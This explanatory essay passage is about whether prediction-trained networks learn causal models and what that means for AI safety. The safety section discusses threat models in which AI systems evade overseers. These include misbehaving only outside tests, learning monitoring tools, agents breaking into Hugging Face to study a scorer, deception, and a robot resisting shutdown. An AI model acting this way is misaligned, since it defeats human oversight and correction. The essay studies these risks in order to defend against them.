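The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states. The probe could miss some of what a network contains, since a network could store the state in a form that 100 examples don't bring out. But a person who knew Newton's laws would use them on a new physics problem after seeing far fewer examples.

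Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to a much simpler world, in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions. Every network they trained predicted only legal moves, but the probe scores differed clearly by architecture. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after training on the same data. The networks tended to merge positions that allow the same next moves, such as the three middle positions on the line, and the same happened with Othello boards. Training had rewarded them only for predicting the next token, which doesn't require telling such positions apart.

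### Three changes to the design

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure on orbits to the design of the network and its training. They changed the format of the positions, the quality of the past positions given to the network in training, and how far back its input went.

Vafa and colleagues cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the original network a token for each bin instead of a numerical position. Every token starts out as a random list of numbers (its embedding), so neighbouring bins are at first no more related than distant ones, and the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the released network had learned this only roughly. When they tried to read the coordinates from the embeddings, R² was 0.86. With such imprecise positions, the network can't accurately calculate the distances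 it needs to calculate gravity.

To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on simple sine waves in one dimension and fitted a formula to the results:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

R² is again a measure of how well the bins' true positions can be read from their embeddings, D is the number of training tokens, and V is the number of bins. More data improves the map. More bins make it worse, because each bin then appears less often in the data. With 7,000 training tokens, for example, the formula gives an R² of 0.99 for 100 bins but only 0.81 for 1,000 bins. To make up for ten times as many bins, the amount of data has to grow by a factor of:

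10^(1.33/1.15) = 14.3

Getting back to 0.99 with 1,000 bins would therefore take about 100,000 tokens. In principle, scale can compensate for a bad format, but very inefficiently.

In practice, when Liu and colleagues used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, more data kept improving the map, but by less and less. Longer embeddings hardly helped beyond about eight numbers per token. Extending the formula to the original orbit network, with its 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, gives a 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value was 0.14. Orbits are not sine waves, so this isn't a clean test, but it is still a good reason not to trust a scaling law far outside the range of data it was fitted to.

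The simplest solution is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain why. To predict a long stretch of an orbit, the network has to treat its own predictions as past positions, so small errors build up. Bins limit this build-up by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Without them, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

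Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this by teaching the network to continue correctly from a slightly wrong past. With the right amount of noise, the version that used numbers beat the best version with bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, it could lose to bins when there was a lot of data, which fits the earlier experience.

With these two changes, the network predicted well but still did not learn gravity. It did so only after Liu and colleagues also shortened the context window, the stretch of past positions that the network receives, from 100 positions to two. Two positions can be enough. Suppose, for example, that a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), and its last two positions were (1, 0) and (0.980, 0.199). If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would arrive at (0.960, 0.397). It actually arrives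 at (0.921, 0.389). The difference, (−0.039, −0.008), points towards the sun and is almost exactly 0.04 times the force per unit of mass. A network given only two positions has to add this correction to predict the next one, and it can hardly do so without computing the force.

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of quantity inside their networks.

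| | Window of 100 positions | Window of 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well forces can be read from the network (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| How well the shape of the ellipse can be read (R²) | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Errors when predicting future positions | smaller | larger |

The last row matters most for the dispute over scale. The network with the long window predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction would therefore favour Kepler's method wherever the architecture allows it. The designers got Newton's forces here by accepting worse predictions.

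### How far the orbit result generalises

The advantage of working from forces should appear when conditions change. Suppose a push from a rocket speeds up the planet on its circular orbit by 10%. Its new orbit would reach 1.53 times its old distance from the sun. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would make errors because some of those positions came from before the push, while a network that works from forces would need only two positions from after it. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage but call it speculation, and neither group tested its networks on a planet that had been pushed.

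The designers also knew the law in advance. They chose a window of two positions because, under Newton's law, the next position depends only on the last two, and they found the forces because they knew to look for them. For an unknown law, a short window could leave out the cause. If an infection takes two weeks to cause symptoms, a model given only the last two days of data can't connect the symptoms to the infection.

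Even within astronomy, the method worked on an easier problem than the original. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same pull, so their network couldn't have learned what a heavier sun would do. In the original data, the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun attracts it, so a network would need at least three.

The particular remedies don't carry over to language models either, because most words don't stand for points on a line and a language model that saw only two tokens would be useless. The general finding may carry over, though. Two networks can both predict well and still learn different things, and a design choice can determine what each one learns. This was one toy domain, but it is one of the few cases where researchers changed the design and saw the learned model change too.

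### Whether varied data could do the same job

People who expect scale to be enough can reasonably argue that the training data was too narrow. The orbit networks could make accurate predictions without learning about forces, because all 20 billion tokens described undisturbed orbits, which an ellipse always fits. If the data had also included rockets, falling apples and planets that something had pushed, learning a separate curve for each would have been harder than learning one law for all of them. Even a network with a long window might then have learned forces.

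This seems plausible, and it fits the earlier conclusion that prediction favours an accurate model when many different predictions depend on it and no shortcut works for all of them. But the reply depends more on the variety of the data than on its amount, so another 20 billion tokens of undisturbed orbits wouldn't help.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, May 2026) tested the effect of adding causal problems directly to training. The researchers had language models write causal models as short computer programs. They could find the effect of an intervention by replacing a line of the program and running it, which let them generate any number of problems with correct answers. They started each program with one variable and added more, one at a time, up to ten. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so recall couldn't help.

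The researchers then had a small model called Qwen2.5 attempt the problems and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. The table shows how often the trained model and several others answered new problems correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable in the system.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
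| The same model after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, without this training | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The right training improved performance on these problems more than doubling the model's size did. The skill also partly transferred to medical problems, none of which were in the training data, although the newer Qwen3 did better on them with no special training.

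The results give some support to both sides. Scores kept rising as the number of training problems grew, and Astorga and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in the range they tested. But the order of training also mattered. With the same total of 64,800 problems, a model trained on small systems first and then on progressively larger ones did better than one trained only on small systems or only on large ones.

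However, every problem included the full causal model, so the training taught Qwen2.5 to use a causal model, not to find one as Newton did. The study supports the claim that suitable data can improve causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that a network would discover causes in a large and varied set of ordinary records.

### A claimed proof that scale can't help

In *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, a preprint that also appeared in May, Kejun Liu (2026) makes the much stronger claim that training for prediction often leads a network to represent the wrong part of the world, and that no amount of data or computation can change this. If that were right, it would settle much of the dispute, so the assumptions deserve a close look.

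Kejun Liu's theorem divides the world into a "system" that somebody cares about and an "environment". A learner has to summarise both in a single number and predict that number's next value. Liu shows that the summary with the smallest error is often not the system alone, and treats every departure from the system as a loss of "causal fidelity".

In the main example, though, the environment drives the system, as air pressure drives the barometer's needle. A summary that tracked only the pressure would have a causal fidelity of zero, even though pressure is the cause and the sensible thing to track. In the main example, predicting the system from its own last value gives an error of 0.174, while predicting it from the environment gives an error of 0.050.

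The theorem's measure of error causes another problem. The learner predicts its own summary, so it can reduce its error by choosing one that hardly changes. In the main example, the system and the environment move in opposite directions, so their sum stays almost constant, and the best summary is close to that sum. This summary has the lowest available error, 0.074, but there is almost nothing to predict. By our calculation from the preprint's figures, the summary's previous value accounts for only about 0.2% of its variation, compared with 92% for the system alone and 96% for the environment alone. The summary also gives slightly more weight to the system than to the environment, contrary to the theorem as stated.

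A language model can't make its task easier this way, because it has to predict the tokens people wrote. It can also represent both the needle and the pressure, because it doesn't have to reduce the world to one number.

The experiments have similar weaknesses. In 2,695 training runs, the networks had an average causal fidelity of 0.49, but networks with random weights would average 0.5. In another test, networks that predicted both the system and the environment made errors 1.82 times as large after the environment changed, while the errors of networks that predicted only the system stayed the same. But the change doubled the random noise in the environment, from 0.2 to 0.4, while the noise in the system stayed at 0.3. If the errors were measured on both quantities, even a perfect predictor's error would have grown by a factor of:

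(0.3² + 0.4²) / (0.3² + 0.2²) = 1.92

So the preprint gives little reason to think that scaling makes language models worse at learning causes. It starts from the sound idea that lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better causal model, but the orbit networks are more convincing evidence of this.

### Why scale and algorithms are hard to separate in large models

Nobody can easily repeat the orbit experiments with the largest language models, because training even one costs so much. Researchers mostly have to compare models that companies have already released. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold each year, while developers also changed the architecture, the data and the training methods. The release date is therefore a confounder, like air pressure in the barometer example. Newer models are larger and also have better algorithms, so a correlation between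 size and causal reasoning doesn't show which was responsible.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family, as METER did with Qwen3, removes part of this problem. But the effect of an algorithm can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied this for prediction loss. It started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 22,000.

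In experiments that removed individual improvements from small transformers, most of the improvements had saved less than half of the computation. Together, all the improvements tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than ten at that scale. In further experiments with LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77 times at the largest scales of 2017.

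Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times over LSTMs by 2023. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better division of computation between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else they counted. Both of the large contributions depend on scale, so a developer who discovered the transformer but had only a small computer would have gained little from it.

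These figures come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so extending them to models thousands of times larger is risky. They also conflict with the source of the earlier estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper looked for improvements of this kind in data on published models and found their effect negligible. The newer study has the advantage of having trained the competing designs under controlled conditions.

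*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and gives a simple formula for an extreme version of it. Let T be the computation used in training and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, so better algorithms always help. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With algorithms at A = 10 and computation at T = 5, capability is 25. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little computation to make use of the better algorithms. If T then rises to 20, capability is 400, but with the old algorithms it would have been only 200. That increase can't be meaningfully divided between scale and algorithms, because the new algorithms added nothing until there was more computation. The paper also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to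 have more computation.

All of this concerns prediction loss, which is easy to measure, and a better algorithm here means one that reaches the same loss with less computation. The orbit experiments suggest that a different kind of algorithmic choice changes what a network learns, even when its predictions are already good. If such choices mostly determine whether a network learns a causal model, efficiency estimates won't show how close we are to getting one. Nobody has yet measured how much each kind of choice matters for language models.

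### Sutskever's new period of research

Sutskever, who argued in 2023 that good prediction requires understanding, has become less confident that more scale is the main thing missing. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

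One of Sutskever's reasons is that the supply of text for pretraining is finite. The one he considers most fundamental is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. The orbit networks differ in a similar way, since one method works on the cases it has practised and the other should also work on new ones. However, Sutskever didn't say that causal models are what is missing, or disclose what he thinks is.

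Sutskever also had trouble separating scale from algorithms. Companies were already using more computation for reinforcement learning, where a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. A value function, which estimates how well the model is doing before it finishes, would let it learn sooner. Sutskever thinks anything that can be done with a value function can also be done without one, only more slowly. He said it was "a little bit ambiguous" whether finding such methods should count as scaling or just as a better use of resources.

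According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He has a stake in the question because he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which he describes as a company for the age of research.

The case for continued scaling is partly practical. Sutskever himself points out that companies like scaling because it is a low-risk investment, while nobody can promise that a research project will find anything. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, more computation also makes good algorithms more valuable, and some ideas that look useless in small experiments may work only in large ones. Besides training on more text, companies can use the computation for reinforcement learning or for generated problems like those of Astorga and colleagues, which wouldn't run out the way human writing does.

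Progress since the interview doesn't show who is right. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose rapidly during 2026, which suggests that models were getting better at learning how new environments work. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from new methods.

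## What follows for safety if causal understanding never emerges

AI systems can already learn some causal relationships: GPT-6 Astra worked out what its own actions did in games it had never seen. But they might never develop a general causal model, which would also cover actions they haven't tried. How reassuring that would be depends on why they didn't develop one, and on whether the danger comes from a system's own plans or from a person who misuses it.

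### Three ways it might fail to emerge

If no AI system ever acquires a general causal model, a system that worked against its overseers would have to rely on trial and error or on tricks that training had happened to reward. It could still be dangerous, because developers who discard every version that misbehaves in a test will keep any version that misbehaves only outside the test, much as the simulated organisms multiplied slowly only while the researcher was measuring them. But the system couldn't foresee a defence it had never met, so it would fail many times after each change in the monitoring, and the overseers could notice those failures. The risk from human misuse would hardly fall, because a human attacker can supply the causal understanding and use the system for its speed and the knowledge it learned from text.

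If present methods fail to produce causal understanding but others would work, the same holds until somebody finds a better method. The change could then be abrupt, because the data centres would already exist and a developer could quickly apply the new method at full scale. Small experiments might give little warning, since some methods show most of their advantage only in large training runs. Overseers would have experience only with systems that couldn't anticipate a new defence, which would be a poor guide to one that could. Human attackers would benefit too, mainly with problems that manuals don't cover, such as diagnosing an unusual failure in a laboratory.

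Causal understanding could also emerge in some subjects but not others, which seems to describe current systems best. It is likely to emerge in subjects that people have written about at length and that a system can practise easily. Software meets both conditions, and so does much of AI oversight, which consists of logs, access permissions, automated tests and published papers about monitoring. A system might therefore understand its overseers' tools long before it understands medicine. The agents that broke into Hugging Face put their effort into learning how a scoring program worked. A system with partial understanding could pose much of the risk of one that plans against its overseers, although it might still misjudge how people would react.

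A human attacker can work around gaps in the system's understanding. If a plan draws on five subjects and the system has an 80% chance of understanding each one, it understands all five for about a third of such plans (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An attacker who can identify those plans can choose one.

### An imitator that copied the brake light

A system can also do damage without an attacker or a hidden aim, by relying on the wrong clue. Researchers call this causal confusion, after the 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. The paper illustrates it with two identical networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, and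 learns to brake for pedestrians.

An invented example shows why training favours a rule based on the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 990 frames. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

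The car was only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. They gave some networks an extra input showing the previous action. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. When the networks acted on their own, those with the extra input either needed many more training recordings to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the networks with the extra input played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

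De Haan and colleagues also reprinted another group's results from a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than one that didn't. But it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), though the counts varied widely.

Their remedy was to experiment. With n possible clues, there are 2ⁿ guesses about which ones the expert uses. They trained one network that could act on any of these guesses, then tested the guesses in the environment or asked the expert about situations where the guesses led to different actions. In the car, someone could switch the light on by hand and see whether the driver braked.

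These were small networks, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had added the misleading clue on purpose. That paper studies a common form of the problem that arises naturally, in which a network that sees past observations learns to repeat its last action. Roboticists were still working on causal confusion in 2025. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl, so it may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. Trying every combination of clues is impossible with images. The robot system in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) turns each image into 153,600 numbers, any of which could be a clue.

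Learning from human preferences has the same weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which systems learned their goals from people's preferences. The systems picked up the wrong causes even with large numbers of comparisons. Developers also use preferences to train language models. If people prefer answers with references because those answers are usually right, a model might learn to add references without becoming more accurate.

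Practice often removes the misleading clue, though more recordings of the same kind don't. A car that ignored pedestrians would soon crash in a simulator, and reinforcement learning would then favour a different rule. Causal confusion should therefore last longest where practice is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or running a power grid, and where nobody has built a good simulator.

### Agents that learn from other people's decisions

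Many newer AI agents coordinate several modules, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) proved a theorem about the errors such agents make when they learn only from records.

Suppose the shop's staff upgraded an order to express delivery only when they knew that the item was in stock, and never wrote this down. In the records, upgraded orders arrive in two days on average. If an agent upgrades every order, they take an average of five days. A model that has learned the records perfectly will still predict two. Song and Cai measure errors by their squares, and the extra error from confusing seeing with doing is:

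(average predicted from the records − average when the agent acts)² = (2 − 5)² = 9

This error would stay at 9 even with a larger model or more records of the same kind. It would be zero if no hidden factor had influenced both the staff's choices and the delivery times.

The mistake can also spread to other modules. If the predicted delay is off by three days and each day of delay leads to two more complaints, the forecast of complaints is off by six, and the squared error is 36. But a delay may affect complaints in several ways that partly cancel out, so a longer chain of modules doesn't always make the error larger. In Song and Cai's simulations, the extra error was 3.4 with a chain of one link, 3.3 with six links and 4.2 with eight.

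The theorem applies the familiar difference between seeing and doing to a new kind of system. An agent wouldn't have this problem if it had learned from its own upgrades and had chosen them using only information it could see.

The simulations support the theorem well. As Song and Cai strengthened the hidden cause, the squared error of the model learned from records rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04. The tests on language-model agents are less convincing. A method that inferred which modules affected which, and checked actions against that structure, completed 54.9% of retail tasks, compared with 33.3% for an agent with a model learned from records. But on airline tasks, an agent given the true causal structure completed only 23.8%, compared with 33.3% for the agent that relied on records.

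In another test, highlighting the current goal raised an agent's success rate from 45% to 75% without changing its causal information. Song and Cai describe most of the agent results as diagnostic comparisons, not rankings. These results don't show how much worse real agents perform without causal knowledge.

### Harm that survival rates can't show

Some safety methods need a causal model even to define what they are meant to prevent. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows this with two treatments for a disease that 50 out of 100 patients survive untreated. Treatment A saves 30 patients who would have died and doesn't affect the others. Treatment B saves 40 who would have died but kills 10 who would have lived. Under either treatment 80 patients live, so survival rates alone can't distinguish the treatment that kills patients from the one that doesn't.

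| | Number of patients | Alive after A | Alive after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Most doctors would choose A, but a system that compares only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally. Even a perfect randomised trial would find 80 survivors per hundred with either treatment and 50 without. Given only those figures, either treatment could have killed anywhere from 0 to 20 patients per hundred who would otherwise have lived. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the treatment works, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

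Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Leaving out the patient's circumstances, which the full definition includes, the harm of action a with outcome y is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under the default | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced for that person, given what actually happened. The "max" means that only cases where the person would have been better off under the default count as harm.

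If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment A's harm is zero, because everyone who died after it would have died anyway. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment B, half would have lived, so the average harm per death is 0.5. Averaged over all patients, the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A system can then maximise U − λh, where λ is the weight it gives to harm. With λ = 1, treatment A scores 0.8 and treatment B scores 0.7.

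Giving deaths after treatment B a lower score can teach the same caution through ordinary feedback, but this may stop working when conditions change. Richens and colleagues prove that for any objective that depends only on what happens, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a policy that is best by that objective needlessly harmful. Another action would be at least as good for the person on average and would do less harm. The result holds even if the system retrains after the change. It requires that the person cares about the outcome, not only about which action the system takes, and that there are at least two alternatives to the default.

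An assistant that avoids risk doesn't necessarily avoid harm. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and can add a guaranteed $10 to whatever it earns. An assistant that dislikes variation never adds the $10, because doing so doesn't make the return any steadier. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, even though the $10 would make its owner better off in every case.

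The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that it is likely. The definition of harm also depends heavily on the choice of default. If treatment B were the hospital's standard treatment, switching to A would count as harming at least 10 patients in every hundred, because B would have saved them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition that uses a default level of wellbeing. That definition also needs a causal model, so neither definition would help a system that lacks one.

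A causal model can have large practical benefits. Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, and estimated that a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions about how patients respond.

### Intent and deception

Overseers also want to know whether a system caused a bad result on purpose or by accident. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by what the system would have done otherwise. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent as the one it chose.

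In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also covers steps towards a goal. If, in order to fetch coffee, a robot resists being switched off, it intends to stay on, because it would stop resisting if nobody could switch it off.

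Deception adds beliefs to this. In the definition that Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, one agent deceives another about a claim if:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision
- the other agent believes the claim, and the claim is false
- it doesn't believe the claim itself

"Believes" here means acting as if the claim were true, and being ready to act differently on learning that it was false.

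They illustrate the definition with a war game in which a signaller is weak 10% of the time. The signaller gets 2 points if the other side doesn't attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak signaller is to retreat. The other side attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore stands its ground and gets 2 points, because retreating would provoke an attack and earn it only 1. If the other side were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. It deceives the other side because it stands its ground in order to prevent an attack, and the other side wrongly acts as if it were strong.

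In two small games like this, Sahbane and colleagues could prevent deception by checking each new policy against the definition. The games had one round, and the program could examine every possible situation, which would be much harder with a real agent.

An agent without causal understanding poses a different problem because it can mislead people without intending to. Ward and colleagues show that overseers can work out what an agent intends from its behaviour if the agent always adapts in the best way to changes like the guaranteed outcome. A system that misleads people out of habit would keep doing so even when it had nothing to gain, so overseers using this test would find no intention. The simulated organisms misled a researcher in this way. Overseers therefore also need to check directly whether people end up with false beliefs, whatever the system intended.

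### Models to inspect, and Scientist AI

Other safety proposals would check a plan before a system carries it out, keep a system safe while it explores, or predict how people will respond to it. In their 2025 paper on agents with many goals, Richens and colleagues point out that all of these proposals need an accurate predictive model of the system and its surroundings. Sceptics doubt that anyone can build such models for complicated real environments. Richens and Everitt suggest reconstructing them from a robust AI agent's decisions.

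If causal understanding never emerges, people could not get causal models from AI systems and would have to build them themselves. Overseers would also lose a way to learn what a system knows that they don't, such as how it expects them to react to a false report. This loss would matter less if the system were also worse at planning around its overseers.

Trying to extract a causal model from a system that has none could be worse than not trying. In the earlier example of a robot and a lever, the point at which the robot changed arms showed how often the lever opened the gate. A robot that always changed arms halfway, out of habit, would give an estimate of 50% for every lever, and nothing in the number would show that it was meaningless. If a system understood only some subjects, the procedure could return a model that was accurate in some places and nonsense in others. Overseers would need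 to compare the model's predictions with what happens before relying on it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid building AI agents altogether. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It would generate causal hypotheses, estimate the probability of each, and weigh them when answering. It could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that an action they propose would do harm.

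The earlier worlds A and B show what this could add. Let Y = 1 mean that something harmful happens. The records fit both worlds equally well, so if the two hypotheses start out equally probable, they stay that way. The chance of harm from setting X to 1 is then:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

A system that treated observing an event as equivalent to causing it would answer 0.9 without indicating that the figure was uncertain. A Scientist AI would report 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other, so people could block the action until someone had run an experiment.

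Bengio's plan for a Scientist AI works only if the true explanation, or something close to it, is among the hypotheses the AI considers. If no AI system could generate good causal hypotheses, the plan would fail. If only present methods fall short, the plan would still be worth pursuing, because it proposes a different method. A Scientist AI with patchy causal understanding would be useful for some questions and misleading for others, unless its stated uncertainty was reliable.

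Even a successful Scientist AI would carry a risk, because people can use an accurate causal model for goals its builders never chose. Someone who stole the system could add a program that searches for actions and use it to plan an attack. Removing the system's own goals would reduce the risk that it plans against its overseers, but would do much less to prevent human misuse.

### Predicting an agent from its record

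Overseers who can't inspect a system's internal model can still watch what it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how well this lets them predict an agent whose choices follow from some internal model of the world. Its proof constructs internal models that fit all the recorded data but give opposite outcomes in situations nobody has observed.

For example, suppose an agent can approve a refund itself or pass it to a person. Of the refunds the agent approved itself, 20% went through with an audit switched off, 10% failed with the audit off, and 70% were handled with the audit on. Now someone switches the audit off permanently. Nobody has seen how that 70% would have turned out without the audit, so the agent's model could put the chance that a refund it approves goes through anywhere from 20% to 90%. If passing a refund to a person works half the time, and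 the agent chooses whichever option it expects to work more often, the overseers can't predict its choice.

Sometimes the record is enough. If the audit had been off in 80% of cases, and 60% of all cases had both the audit off and a successful refund, the range would be 60% to 80%, and the agent would approve the refund itself.

Both predictions assume that one consistent model guides the agent's choices. Without one, the agent might approve refunds on Mondays and pass them on on other days because of an accident of training, and even the second prediction could fail. So a system without a causal model could be less capable of plotting but also harder to predict. The overseers would have to test it in the new conditions, starting with cases where a mistake would do little damage.

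### The two planning errors

If overseers plan as though causal understanding will never emerge and are wrong, they will probably have relied on fixed monitoring and on tests that a capable system could recognise. They might discover their mistake only after a system had got around both, when it could be too late to change them.

They can also plan for causal understanding that never emerges. They would then waste some money on defences against a planner that never arrives. The greater danger would be trusting harm calculations or extracted models that had no real causal knowledge behind them. They might also look for hidden motives in a system that was only confused. In the brake-light example, covering the dashboard would save pedestrians, but investigating what the car wanted would not.

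Let p be the probability that causal understanding emerges, L₁ the loss from being unprepared for it, and L₂ the loss from preparing for it needlessly. If overseers had to choose one plan, preparing would have the lower expected loss when:

p > L₂ / (L₁ + L₂)

If being unprepared for causal understanding would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly expecting it, preparing is worthwhile when the probability that it emerges is above about 5%. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. Nobody knows the real figures, but being unprepared is probably more harmful, because overseers can discover misplaced trust through ordinary testing and correct it. If understanding emerges in some domains but not others, overseers could make both errors at once, by underestimating a system's grasp of computer security and overestimating its grasp of medicine.

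Several precautions make sense under any of these assumptions:

- Restrict what a system can reach, and require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. This limits the damage from a hostile system, a confused one or a human attacker who has taken control of it.
- Make failed attempts costly, since the risk of being noticed adds up over a long attack like the earlier one with 32 steps. A system with better foresight would fail less often, so this can't be the only defence.
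- Change one thing at a time during testing, including things that shouldn't matter, such as a dashboard light. This can reveal causal confusion before a system is in use, and shows where its understanding is good.
- Run a small randomised trial before letting a system make decisions in a new setting. The trial measures the average effects of its actions whether or not it understands them, although it can't detect the kind of harm that treatment B does.
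- Protect likely targets, such as hospital networks, and keep safeguards against misuse in place, since human attackers can do damage with the systems that already exist.
- Repeat the safety tests whenever the training method changes, even if the new model is no larger, because a new method could supply the understanding that earlier systems lacked.

Harm penalties and extracted models can be useful additions once someone has checked the causal model behind them against real interventions. Until then, passing a test that depends on that model shouldn't be grounds for giving a system wider access.
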